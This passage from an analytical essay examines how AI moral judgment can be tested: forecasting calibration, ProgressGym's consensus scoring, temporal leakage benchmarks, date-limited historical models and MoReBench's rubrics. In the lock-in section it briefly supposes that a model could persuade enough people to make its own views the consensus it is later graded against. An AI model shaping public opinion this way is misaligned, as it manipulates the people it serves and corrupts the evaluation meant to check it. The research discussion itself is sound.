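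Most of that mismatch came from underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. The best-fitting correction would turn a stated 75% into 90%. Mandel and Barnes derived it from the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it. Still, the Canadian record showed that these analysts should be more certain, which no inquiry into a single failure could have shown. An inquiry into Iraq, for example, would suggest that analysts should be less certain.

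Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, reply that the questions behind the Canadian forecasts may have been easy. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, where conditions vary little, can get a better Brier score than an equally skilled one in St. Louis. Nearly all the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and more than half earned a perfect or almost perfect score. Experts rated the difficulty of the questions afterwards, when hindsight could make a surprising event seem obvious.

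In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2018) scored 2,013 forecasts by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts again did very well, and they did no worse on the key judgments that agencies present as most authoritative. This is evidence against the idea that trivial questions had made their record look better, although key judgments can be easy too.

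Translating words into numbers makes scoring possible but discards information. *Value of Precision* (2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test the effect of rounding exact probabilities to categories like those recommended to intelligence analysts, and found that accuracy consistently fell. If an analyst believes the chance is 78% but can only write "likely", the reader has to guess a number between 55% and 80%.

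Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies still don't track their accuracy. Even an agency that did could score only part of its work against outcomes. The 1,514 Canadian forecasts came from a set of 3,881 judgments. Some of those judgments were conditional on another event, and some were too vague to score. About a quarter were explanations, such as why a government had acted as it did. Later events couldn't show whether those were right, just as what the river did couldn't show whether the second mayor did wrong.

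The Brier score also penalizes a missed event and an equally confident false alarm equally. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of an analyst whose only error is about the Third World War, and who should not expect much praise for being right about everything else. An agency could penalize misses more heavily, but it would first have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one war.

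## Later moral consensus as the answer key

A consensus key grades moral judgments against the opinions of later generations instead of later events. A model would earn a point for condemning a slaveholder of 1750, because nearly everyone now does.

Later moral consensus is attractive as an answer key because a panel of contemporaries can share a mistake. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, quotes Aristotle's description of justly acquiring slaves as "a species of hunting or war". Most free Athenians would probably have accepted this, so a key based on their judgments would have marked the right answer wrong, however large the panel. A system that learned from the opinions of its own day and still reached verdicts that people accepted only centuries later would seem able to avoid the errors of its time. That would be very useful to know about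 an AI model, since we presumably make moral mistakes that we haven't noticed.

### How ProgressGym scores moral change

*ProgressGym* is the fullest attempt to measure moral change. It describes the risk of lock-in, in which chatbots learn today's moral beliefs and repeat them to users, making those beliefs harder to outgrow. To counter this, it proposes training models to imitate the process by which moral beliefs have improved.

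The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. They then further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3 on each century's texts, producing 18 models, two for each of nine centuries. Each model stands in for the people of its century.

The researchers ask a model multiple-choice questions to find out what it values. In one, a student who missed an assignment can accept the situation or blame a family tragedy. Each model's answers to 5,104 questions produce a profile of 19 numbers for matters such as honesty and group loyalty. The researchers compare two profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their numbers are in the same proportions.

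The tasks go through history a century at a time. At each step, the AI being tested learns from the answers of that century's model.

| Task | What raises the score | Full marks |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow** | The AI's values resemble those of the current century. | 8 |
| **Predict** | The AI's values resemble those of later centuries. | 45 |
| **Coevolve** | Simulated people, who learn from both the AI and the next century's model, come to resemble later centuries. | 45 |

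Suppose Predict covered only three centuries, with a similarity of 0.7 between neighbouring centuries and 0.4 between the first and third. For each century, the researchers take the AI's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then add up the results. An AI with the first century's values scores 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.1. An AI with the third century's values scores 1.0 each time, for the maximum total of 3.0.

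In the full task, an AI that simply held twenty-first-century values from the start would therefore get full marks without foresight or any reasons for its views. This would be true even if those values were terrible. If slavery had returned everywhere in the twenty-first century, the test would reward approval of slavery. The researchers say they made no assumptions about which direction counts as progress. This keeps their own morals out of the score, but it means that "progress" here is only resemblance to the values of later people.

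The task may not measure foresight very well either. The researchers compared AIs that learned each century's current values with AIs that learned a projection of the trend. Under one training method, an AI that made no projection had the best Predict score, 31.7, compared with 31.3 and 30.1 for the two kinds of projection. Under another method, the more elaborate projection scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. The researchers call these results exploratory.

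One difficulty is that on some dimensions all nine centuries' models gave similar answers, which left little change to predict. Basic morality may have been stable, as the researchers suggest, but they also acknowledge that the models reflect historical values only to a limited extent. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it saw anything medieval. When someone asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the King, it replied that the King "is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. (Training a model only on old text avoids this problem, although, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports of its Polish models, the result reproduces the period's prejudices.)

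### Forecasting opinion

More recent work has treated forecasting values as a separate task. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, gave language models past results from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and asked them to predict later ones. The share who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the actual figure was 55%. Part of the fall may reflect the survey's move from in-person interviews to web questionnaires.

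GPT-4o made a bad forecast, but that is not evidence about whether same-sex relations are wrong. Someone who disapproved of them and expected a backlash would have forecast better, and would score higher on a test that counts agreement with later opinion as moral insight.

A model can also agree with later generations for reasons they would reject. It might condemn slavery only because free workers are more productive. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) found a milder form of this in 500 cases based on ETHICS. Even when models reached the same verdict as most human annotators, they put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping.

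Another problem with a consensus key is that today's models may help form the consensus. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them, and then learn from the result. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions of GPT came out, which fits the hypothesis. A model that persuaded enough people would eventually score well on a consensus key even if it had been wrong. ProgressGym's Coevolve task at least simulates this influence and compares the simulated people with a history in which the AI played no part, but nobody will have such a history for the coming century.

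### A random walk or an arc

To use later opinion as the standard, we need some reason to think that it is better than earlier opinion. The obvious reason, that people have given up slavery, torture and wars of conquest, shows improvement only if our present views of those practices are correct, which is what the answer key was supposed to establish. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks for AI values in general can measure how close a system comes to the true objective only if we already have a formal statement of that objective.

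(People don't always flatter their own age. Many believe that people used to be kinder and more honest, an illusion that Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, reduced by having participants talk to a model trained on text from before 1930. But that belief concerns how people behaved, not which acts are wrong.)

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel looks for non-circular evidence of whether history moves toward moral truth. He imagines a culture's values as positions on 26 scales from −1 to +1. One scale might measure support for racial equality and another the importance of sexual purity. If values follow a random walk, they drift with no overall direction, and every generation approves of its own values. If history follows an arc toward moral truth, each scale has a correct position that cultures tend to move toward over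 time. For example, if +0.8 is correct, a culture at −0.6 should move toward it, with some reversals, and a culture already near +0.8 should tend to stay there.

A long trend in one culture is weak evidence for an arc. Nine centuries contain eight century-to-century changes. If each change were a coin toss, a given value would have a 1 in 128 chance of moving in the same direction all eight times. With 26 independent values, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18%. An anonymous reader of Schwitzgebel's post adds that a random walk may have momentum, so that a value already rising tends to keep rising. This would make long trends more common even if values were not moving toward any truth. Schwitzgebel agrees and suggests looking for trends that different cultures share.

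*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared 76 countries using surveys from 1981 to 2022. Countries came to differ more on 27 of 40 values. When the surveys began, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis considered obedience an important quality in children. By the latest surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

This divergence counts against the simple view that all countries' values are converging. It doesn't rule out eventual convergence, because countries moving toward the same values at different speeds will grow further apart before they come together. Some of the divergence did arise because Western countries changed while others didn't. But Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience, which different speeds can't explain. Four decades is also a short time in which to tell a lasting difference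 from a temporary reversal.

Even if Schwitzgebel's tests found an arc, it might not lead to moral truth. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested to him that the dominance of capitalism could produce such an arc. Another reader proposed that larger cooperating groups outcompete smaller ones, so ideas of wider solidarity spread. We might welcome those ideas, but their success would not by itself show that they were true.

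### Changes that came through argument

Huemer accepts that we can't use our culture's values to prove that those values are right, so he argues from how values have changed. Over the centuries, societies have moved towards treating people as equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence. He thinks these values fit together well enough to be a plausible moral truth, and that the best explanation for why so many societies have moved towards them is that they are correct.

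*Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, replies that the pattern depends on when one looks. One speaker, Berenice, points out that the West began colonizing on a large scale around 1450. Someone using Huemer's reasoning in 1750 could have concluded that history was tending towards colonialism, and that colonialism was therefore right.

A better reply to the random walk objection is to look at how opinions changed. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published an autobiography describing the horrors of a slave ship. British readers who turned against slavery after reading it had learned something relevant to whether slavery was wrong, unlike people who adopt a new creed because a conqueror demands it.

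Suppose open debate moves opinion towards the better view three times out of four. By Bayes' rule, a change of opinion that came through debate would then raise our confidence in the new view from 50% to 75%. If fashion is equally likely to move opinion either way, a change that came through fashion would leave our confidence at 50%. Nobody knows the real figure for debate, but as long as it is better than chance, the change is some evidence for the new view.

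There is evidence that arguments influence the direction of moral change. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from 94 societies to study 33 moral issues. The researchers found that opinion tended to move towards positions that people could support with arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. The effect was stronger in societies that relied more on such arguments, which might help explain why societies' values have diverged. So moral change doesn't look like pure drift, although an argument can be persuasive without being sound.

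If later opinion deserves weight because of the arguments and testimony behind it, a test writer can often use those directly. Equiano's account was available in 1789, so a test could give it to a model along with the slave traders' defence and ask for a verdict, without waiting for later generations to agree. Later opinion is also better partly because it includes people whom earlier panels left out, but including them doesn't require time to pass. A panel in Virginia in 1750 that included enslaved people would have judged slavery very differently from a panel of planters.

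### The reformers nobody remembers

A test writer who wants cases of moral foresight will probably think first of abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage. We remember these people largely because later generations agreed with them. If all 20 cases in a test come from this group, a model that always sides with the reformer will score 100%. Adding 180 reformers whose causes failed would lower that model's score to 10%.

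Chance alone can make some reformers look morally prescient. Suppose values follow a random walk, and 1,000 people each reject the prevailing view on three unrelated issues. If each of their positions has a 50% chance of becoming the consensus, about 125 of them will match the later consensus on all three. A historian who studied only those 125 might conclude that they had unusual moral insight.

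Reformers often had mixed records by this standard. The American campaigner Susan B. Anthony fought against slavery, for women's right to vote, and for limits on the sale of alcohol. Most people now accept the first two causes, but few want to ban alcohol. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers supported forced sterilization, which they presented as a scientific way to help future generations. A test that includes Anthony's campaign for the vote but leaves out sterilization can't distinguish a model with good judgment from one that agrees with anything that sounds like reform.

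Expecting later generations to agree with you doesn't show foresight. Vox once asked 15 experts which present practices people would find unthinkable in 50 years. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, all but one assumed that people would come to share their own views.

### Judging the past by present standards

Even if today's consensus about slavery is right, that doesn't settle how to judge someone who lived before it formed. In *History Will Judge*, Grigoriev (2020) asks why a later judgment should be better. Historians may find memos that were secret at the time, but contemporaries also knew things that historians can't recover. The best argument for waiting to judge is that distance in time can make people less partisan. But later generations have their own prejudices, and periods of moral agreement often give way to new disputes.

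Grigoriev draws on David Hume, who thought we should judge a person's qualities by the results they usually have, not by their "actual Operation, which depends on chance". Hume held that Brutus's love of liberty was a virtue even though it helped to destroy the Roman republic. Grigoriev adds that a quality's usual results depend on the period. Traits that served people well in an age of tribal warfare may do harm in a commercial society, so a historian has to consider their usual results at the time.

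This is close to the ex ante standard, but it includes moral arguments in the information a person could have had. Aristotle knew of an objection to slavery, since he reports that some people thought it unjust because it rested on force. He is more to blame than a farmer who had never heard anyone question it, much as Clifford's shipowner is more to blame than an owner with no reason to doubt his ship. A consensus key that records only that slavery was wrong can't capture that difference. If a test asks how much blame each man deserves, its key needs to account for which objections he had heard and how easily he could have thought of the others himself.

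### When to stop counting

An answer key based on later moral consensus depends on when someone writes it. The United States banned alcohol nationally in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. A test writer in 1921 could have counted Susan B. Anthony's campaign against alcohol as vindicated, while one in 1934 could have counted it as a mistake.

Answer keys based on consequences have a more serious form of the same problem. Hume thought that Robert Walpole, the British prime minister, had done more harm through the bad precedents he set than through his actions. Grigoriev notes that judging Walpole by consequences therefore depends on whether one takes a short or a long view, and on how much damage those precedents eventually did.

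In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that the consequences of an act continue indefinitely, and that we have no idea what most of them will be. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. More than two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. If rightness depends on all the actual consequences, sparing her may have been a terrible mistake, but nobody can work out whether killing her would have led to something worse.

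Ordinary acts can have effects on this scale because they change who is born. When the first mayor orders an evacuation, couples spend the night on buses instead of at home, and some will conceive different children than they otherwise would have. Those children will have descendants. The verdict may keep reversing even if we count only the effects we can trace. On the morning after a dry night, the evacuation looks like a waste. If it reveals that half the buses don't work, and the town repairs them in time for a real flood ten years later, it looks excellent. If residents then ignore the next warning because they remember the false alarm, it looks bad again.

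The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when we calculate expected outcomes. Lenman doubts that we are entitled to assume this. Even if we are, the assumption helps only the mayor, who decides before the river rises and can leave those effects out. Someone writing an answer key based on consequences has to record what actually followed, and must choose whether to stop counting the next morning, after ten years or after two thousand.

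## Test cases whose ending the model already knows

In September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Suppose a test writer asks a model whether this decision was defensible, given what Chamberlain knew. The writer ends the case on the night of the signing and leaves the war out of the answer key. But the model was trained on many accounts of what happened between then and 1945.

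An ending can influence a model even when the prompt leaves it out, unlike in the experiments with lucky and unlucky endings, where researchers stated it. The model may remember the ending from its training data, and neutral wording won't stop it from remembering Munich. Or the person who wrote the case may have known the ending and chosen details that point to it, so that even a model that had never heard of Munich could pick up hints.

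Researchers have measured both kinds of temporal leakage, but only in prediction and diagnosis, so applying their results to moral tests is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because judging a decision by what was known at the time requires setting aside the same kind of knowledge. The effects could still be larger or smaller in moral tests.

### Knowing a fact and using it

The benchmark *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025; final version 2026) separates memorization from leakage. A model has memorized a later fact if it can recall that fact when asked directly. It leaks the fact if it uses it when told to answer a question as of an earlier date. Memorization isn't a fault in itself, since historians also know how the events they study turned out. The researchers therefore check which later facts a model has memorized, then look for leakage of only those facts.

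One of the four tasks uses about 300 events that nobody could have foreseen, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. The model has to imagine that it is a week, a month or a year before the event and say exactly when the event happened. A correct date counts as a leak. The table shows how often models leaked when the prompt only set the imagined date, and when it also told them not to use later information.

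| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% → 38% | 34% → 10% | 12% → 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% → 27% | 35% → 5% | 28% → 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% → 98% | 97% → 94% | 86% → 72% |

These figures may overstate the problem. Asking when a ship ran aground implies that it did, which contradicts the instruction to imagine an earlier date, so the model must favor one over the other.

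The share price task avoids this contradiction. The model predicts a company's share price a year ahead, and a prediction within 3% of the real price counts as a leak. The instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage from 87% to 7%, but the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491. Someone who didn't know the future would probably have stayed closer to the analysts. GPT-4o seems to have steered away from the price it remembered instead of reasoning without it. A model told to ignore the war might similarly overcorrect and be too kind to Chamberlain.

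In another task, models had to list notable computer science papers published before a given date. GPT-4o's leakage was 82% without the instruction and 86% with it. Liu and colleagues also found that more accurate answers tended to contain more leakage, so a test that rewards accuracy alone can favour the models that leak most.

Newer models still leak, as Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* when they put the questions about unforeseeable events to three models from early 2026. With a cutoff 30 days before the event, GPT-5.4 leaked on 7% of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 on 5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 41%. With a cutoff one day before, all three leaked on 44% to 50%. The high rates just before the event are a concern for moral tests, because a case often stops just before its result.

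### What a date brings back

Interpreting a situation is closer to moral judgment than supplying a date is. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models the American economic figures for a given month, as the government first published them, and asked for eight hypotheses about where the market was heading. Each month appeared in four versions, one with its date and other identifying context, one with only the date, one with neither, and one with a date wrong by five and a half years.

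Jia then compared how often a model's answers were pessimistic in 11 crisis months, such as those of the 2008–09 financial crisis, and in 36 calm months. If showing the model the date widens the gap between crisis and calm months, its answers probably draw on memorized information.

Adding the date widened the gap in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap grew by 33 percentage points. The pessimism also followed the stated date when that date was false. Claude Sonnet 5's gap was 45 points larger when Jia sorted the mislabelled months by their false dates than by their true ones. Adding the date made little difference for months after a model's training, which the model could not remember.

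Some of this knowledge was available at the time. Anyone living in October 2008 knew there was a crisis, even if that month's economic figures didn't yet show it. Jia therefore claims only that the models draw on knowledge of the period, which need not include the outcome. Adding "1938" to the Chamberlain case would likewise lead a model to draw on facts he knew, such as the state of Britain's air defences, as well as facts about the war. If the verdict then changed, we couldn't tell which set of facts had caused the change.

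Removing the dates from a case does not reliably disguise it. When Jia did this and asked the models to work out the dates from the figures, GPT-5.5 named the right year for every month before its training ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 96% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 95%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 20%. Some of this is inference rather than memory, since Claude Sonnet 5 also got the year right for 3 of 8 months that it could not have remembered.

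A model that can recognise a case won't necessarily use what it knows about it. Jia's results suggest that disguising a case often helps, but as Jia puts it, "masking removes the trigger, not the knowledge". Masking can also leave the main clue in place. For GPT-5.4-mini, the other context had a larger effect than the date, so deleting only the date would have left 57% of the combined effect.

Munich would probably be easier to recognise than a table of economic figures. Even without names, a model can identify a prime minister who flies to meet a dictator and lets him take a neighbour's mountainous borderland. Changing more of the story would disguise it better, but would also remove facts that matter to the decision, such as France's treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia.

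### A case written by someone who knew

People who build medical benchmarks usually guard against hindsight by rejecting case descriptions that name the diagnosis. Many also use a simulator, a model that makes up results for tests the hospital never ran, and instruct it not to reveal the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues tested whether these precautions address the main problem.

Telling the simulator the diagnosis made its laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. The description of the case mattered much more. The share of correct diagnoses rose from about 25% with arrival information to 40% with summaries and 45% with discharge histories.

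The arrival information consisted of the patient's sex, main complaint, vital signs, allergies, past illnesses and family history. A filter taken from an existing benchmark rejected about 35% of the summaries because they included the diagnosis, but nearly half of those that passed still contained a word from the list of diagnosis names. Deleting those words did not narrow the gap.

In an invented example from the study, a 68-year-old woman arrives feeling weak, with a fast pulse and low blood pressure. A summary written after her stay mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. The summary never names gastrointestinal bleeding, so a filter would accept it, but these details make the diagnosis much easier to guess.

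Rewriting the arrival information as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the summaries probably didn't help just because they were easier to read. The gap also appeared when the researchers repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients, using a criterion for success they had fixed in advance. The summaries raised accuracy by 11.1 points and the discharge histories by 18.1.

Models that could order examinations before diagnosing also scored higher with the later texts, by 7.2 and 12.5 points, but their ranking hardly changed. A benchmark with this flaw may therefore still show which model is best at diagnosis while exaggerating how good it is. But in the tool-choice experiment, bad luck swayed some models far more than others. If the same is true of moral verdicts, hints about the ending could change how models rank on moral tests as well as their scores.

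The black stools also show why the gap is only an upper bound on hindsight. Without notes from the doctor's first conversation with the woman, nobody can tell whether she mentioned them at once, which would involve no hindsight, or whether the writer picked them out of twenty complaints because the diagnosis was already known. (The bound isn't quite strict. The past illnesses in the arrival information also came from the discharge summary, so it may contain a little hindsight itself, which would make the gap too small.)

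### Cases from history books

A historian writing about Munich knows which warnings came true, so the account will probably quote Winston Churchill and may leave out an official whose equally confident warning proved wrong. The word "appeasement" also hints at the outcome, and a filter that deleted "1945" and "Second World War" would leave it in. Chamberlain used the word approvingly for his own policy, but to a modern reader it sounds like a condemnation.

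Some details would give Chamberlain knowledge he never had. The Hossbach memorandum records a meeting in November 1937 at which Hitler discussed taking Czechoslovakia by force. It became public only after the war, but a test writer could easily copy it from a history book as background because it predates his decision.

Suppose a model condemns Chamberlain in 80% of runs when it reads a historian's account, and in 50% when it reads a short summary of government papers from the time. As before, the 30-point difference is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, which may explain only part of it. Chamberlain had already met Hitler twice that month, and the historian may describe impressions from those meetings that the summary leaves out.

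Unlike Zhu and colleagues, historians have a large supply of cabinet minutes and dispatches written before anyone knew the result. Building cases from these would take more work than adapting a textbook. Someone who knows about the war would still choose which pages to include, though a rule fixed in advance, such as using everything the cabinet received that week, would limit the choice. Even with these documents, the model could still draw on what it learned about Munich in training.

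### Asking a model to set the ending aside

A cutoff prompt is easy to add, but its wording and placement affect how well it works. Ding and colleagues found that "Use only information available before [date]" led to less leakage than "Assume today is [date]", and that the instruction worked better before the question than after it. A tester can also use a second prompt to ask the model to check its own answer. This cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's leakage from 97% to 20% on events a week away, but did not reliably help when models had to write several facts about a topic.

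Role-play has similar limits. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer questions as a writer in 1914 would. Expert readers found 64% of its answers plausible for that date. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers included disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which reveal the later knowledge the model was supposed to ignore.

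Another method checks each reason separately, which takes more computation because each case requires web searches and several rounds of generation. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a system that splits a model's explanation into single claims, searches for the date each became public, and discards those that came too late. The model must then base its prediction only on the remaining claims.

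They tested it by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to rank five companies' stock returns for the six months starting in December 2019, which included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Leakage here is the proportion of later information in the model's stated reasons, weighted by how much each reason affected the prediction. Accuracy is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match.

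| Method | Leakage in stated reasons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff mentioned | 17.1% | 0.54 |
| Cutoff in the prompt | 3.4% | 0.52 |
| Claim-by-claim checking | 0.1% | 0.17 |

The prompt removed most of the later facts from the explanations but hardly reduced accuracy. If the model had stopped using what it remembered about the pandemic, its predictions should have become much worse, as they did with claim-by-claim checking. That method may also have excluded some legitimate knowledge, so 0.17 isn't an exact measure of what an uninformed model could do. A model might similarly condemn Chamberlain because of the war but give only reasons that were available in 1938, so checking the dates of its reasons would not reveal the war's influence.

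Predictions of US Supreme Court rulings were more encouraging. Under all three methods, the stated reasons contained almost no later information, and accuracy was similar. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large body of precedent that the model can use without knowing the ruling. Moral questions may be more like these cases than like share prices, since a model can argue from principles much older than the decision being judged.

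### Training a model to reject later facts

Ding and colleagues trained the model instead of changing the prompt. The same answer can be acceptable for one cutoff and a leak for another, so they thought that training a model to imitate good answers would not teach it the rule. Each training example contains a question, a cutoff, a possible answer, and a critique, written by GPT-5.4, that explains whether the answer relies on later facts.

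On unforeseeable events, this training reduced leakage from 77% to under 1% in a small Qwen model, and from 70% to 6% in a larger one. Training on correct answers reduced it only to 36% and 21%. But all of these questions were about events after the cutoff, so a model that had only learned to decline such questions would have done just as well. When the models had to write facts about a topic as of an earlier date, leakage fell less, from about 22% to 14% and from 23% to 12%, and accuracy improved slightly.

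The study covers two fairly small, older models and two tasks. The larger drawback for evaluators is that the method requires retraining the model, which outsiders usually can't do with a company's closed model. Even if they could, they would be testing a different model from the one people use.

### Models that stop at a date

A model can't have learned about the Second World War if its training text ends before the war. The historical models in ProgressGym don't meet this condition, because they were built from a model already trained on modern text. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers treat a second world war as unlikely.

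However, the model still knows some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such details can enter the training data because old books sometimes contain later text, such as a modern editor's introduction, and archives sometimes record the wrong date for a document. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to help train it for conversation, which they acknowledge makes its behaviour less true to the period.

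These models are also much less capable than modern ones. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model only on text from 1700 to 1913, then taught it to converse using answers drawn from documents of that period. The base model scored 28% on a set of hard school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. A smaller modern model scored 52%. Some of this gap comes from questions that are unfair to a model from 1913. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that made no sense in 1930, the gap between their model and a modern twin roughly halved. Poor scans of old books account for some of the rest.

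The cost of training a model on historical text depends on scale. Underwood and colleagues estimate that training GPT-1914, a very small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, would have cost $1,440 at commercial prices. They spent $29.50 adapting a modern model to the style of the period, but experts could still often tell its writing from genuine period text.

A model with the right cutoff may not exist for a given decision. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to a project summary on daily.dev. The 1933 model would lack most of what Chamberlain knew about Hitler's government, while the 1939 model's training data could include reports of Germany breaking the Munich agreement. A suitable model is easier to find for more recent decisions, since *Wieszcz-XIX* lists ChronoGPT, a family of models with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

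A date-limited model also lacks whatever people have learned about morality since its cutoff. Suppose a 1913 model and a modern one disagree about a colonial war. Only the modern model's training data includes the war's outcome and a century of later arguments against empire, and either could explain the disagreement. As with retraining, the date-limited model's verdicts also provide little direct evidence about the modern model that a developer wants to test.

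### Decisions made after training ended

An evaluator can test a modern model without changing it by using decisions made after its training data ends. The official cutoff is a fairly good guide to that date. Jia compared it with the last month whose market outcomes each model could recall, and for five of the seven models with an official cutoff, recall ended three to eight months before it. But GPT-5.4-mini's recall extended one month past its official cutoff, and some companies don't publish one. Jia's full audit cost $19 to $30 for two mid-priced models and at least $115 for GPT-5.5. The evaluator also has to turn off web search so the model can't look up what happened.

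Using recent decisions can also solve the wording problem if someone writes the case before the result is known, because the ending then can't influence the writer or the model. But this leaves fewer cases to choose from, excluding historical ones such as Munich, and new cases are constantly needed because the next model may have read how the old ones turned out.

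## Tests that score moral reasoning instead of the verdict

Because it is so hard to remove the outcome from a case, an evaluator might grade a model's reasoning and ignore its verdict. For example, the evaluator can check whether an answer weighs the danger of a flood against the burden of evacuating, regardless of whether the flood comes. Hospitals apply the same idea when they check which treatments patients received instead of counting deaths.

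### How MoReBench works

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores moral reasoning on 1,000 scenarios, each ending with a question about what to do. In about 59% of them a person wants advice, and in the rest the model has to act, for example as an AI that coaches chess students. The researchers drew on earlier datasets, ethics debates and news cases, and used a language model to make many of the choices harder.

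Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, then wrote down what good reasoning about each scenario should include or avoid. They produced 23,018 criteria, 20 to 49 for each scenario. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and fewer than one in ten have negative weights. A second expert reviewed each list of criteria, or rubric.

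An AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, reads a response and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the share of the total weight that the response earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones. To check the grader, the researchers had two experts grade the same 300 responses and treated one expert's answers, picked at random, as correct. The AI grader matched those answers about as well as the other expert did (77 against 75, where 100 is perfect agreement). It can therefore stand in for an expert at applying the criteria, whether or not they are the right ones.

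### Scoring one answer

In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to go for the summit. The team has one chance this season to collect data that might lead to treatments for hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. But Alex, the most reliable climber, has mild confusion and slow reactions, which are early signs of altitude sickness. Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's friend, wants to continue.

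The rubric has 18 positive criteria with a total weight of 45 and two negative ones with a total of 6. The table groups them and shows the scores for an imaginary answer that recommends turning back because a rescue would be nearly impossible.

| What the criteria cover | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out the dilemma, the options and the values at stake | 13 | 13 |
| Costs of turning back: funding, reputations, a possible treatment for hypoxia | 7 | 4 (omits the treatment) |
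| Dangers of going on, for Alex, the others and the project | 12 | 2 (mentions only the burden of caring for Alex) |
| Maya's wish to continue, and respect for it | 5 | 0 |
| A clear conclusion that follows from the reasons and values given | 8 | 8 |
| Not calling one option universally correct, and not leaving Alex behind with Maya | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **51** | **33** |

The answer scores 33/51, or 65%. It would get the same score whether Alex recovered within the hour or died on the way down, so luck can't affect the score. If the answer added that turning back is always right, its score would drop to 59%. A blank page would score 12%, because it makes neither of the two mistakes.

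An answer that recommended the summit could do just as well, since this rubric requires a clear conclusion without specifying which. To test whether the rubrics favour one side, the researchers had philosophers write essays for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two sets of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and the difference was not significant. (Not every rubric has to be neutral. The instructions let experts require a particular answer, for instance where all reasonable arguments lead to it.)

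Some of the climbing criteria are debatable. Two of them, worth 5 points, depend on Alex being the strongest climber, but the scenario describes Alex only as the most reliable. And a doctor who believes a confused climber must always go down could lose 3 points for saying so.

### High marks for harmlessness, low marks for logic

Chiu and colleagues graded 14 models' final answers and their thinking traces, the text a reasoning model produces before it answers. The average score was 72 for final answers and 55 for traces. For closed models, the available trace is usually a summary, so some low trace scores may mainly reflect how little the company discloses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 74 on its answers but only 36 on its traces.

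The traces met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on logic, which concern how a model fits competing considerations together. In *MoReBench*, a post for the AI company Scale, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) conclude that models have learned to follow safety rules without learning to reason soundly. That is a lot to infer from the gap, because harmlessness criteria can be very easy to meet, as the blank page shows, and a trace can fail a logic criterion just by leaving a step unstated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, lost points in the chess scenario because it did not say that students who rely on an AI's hints will do worse in tournaments. The gap was smaller in final answers, at 85% against 65%.

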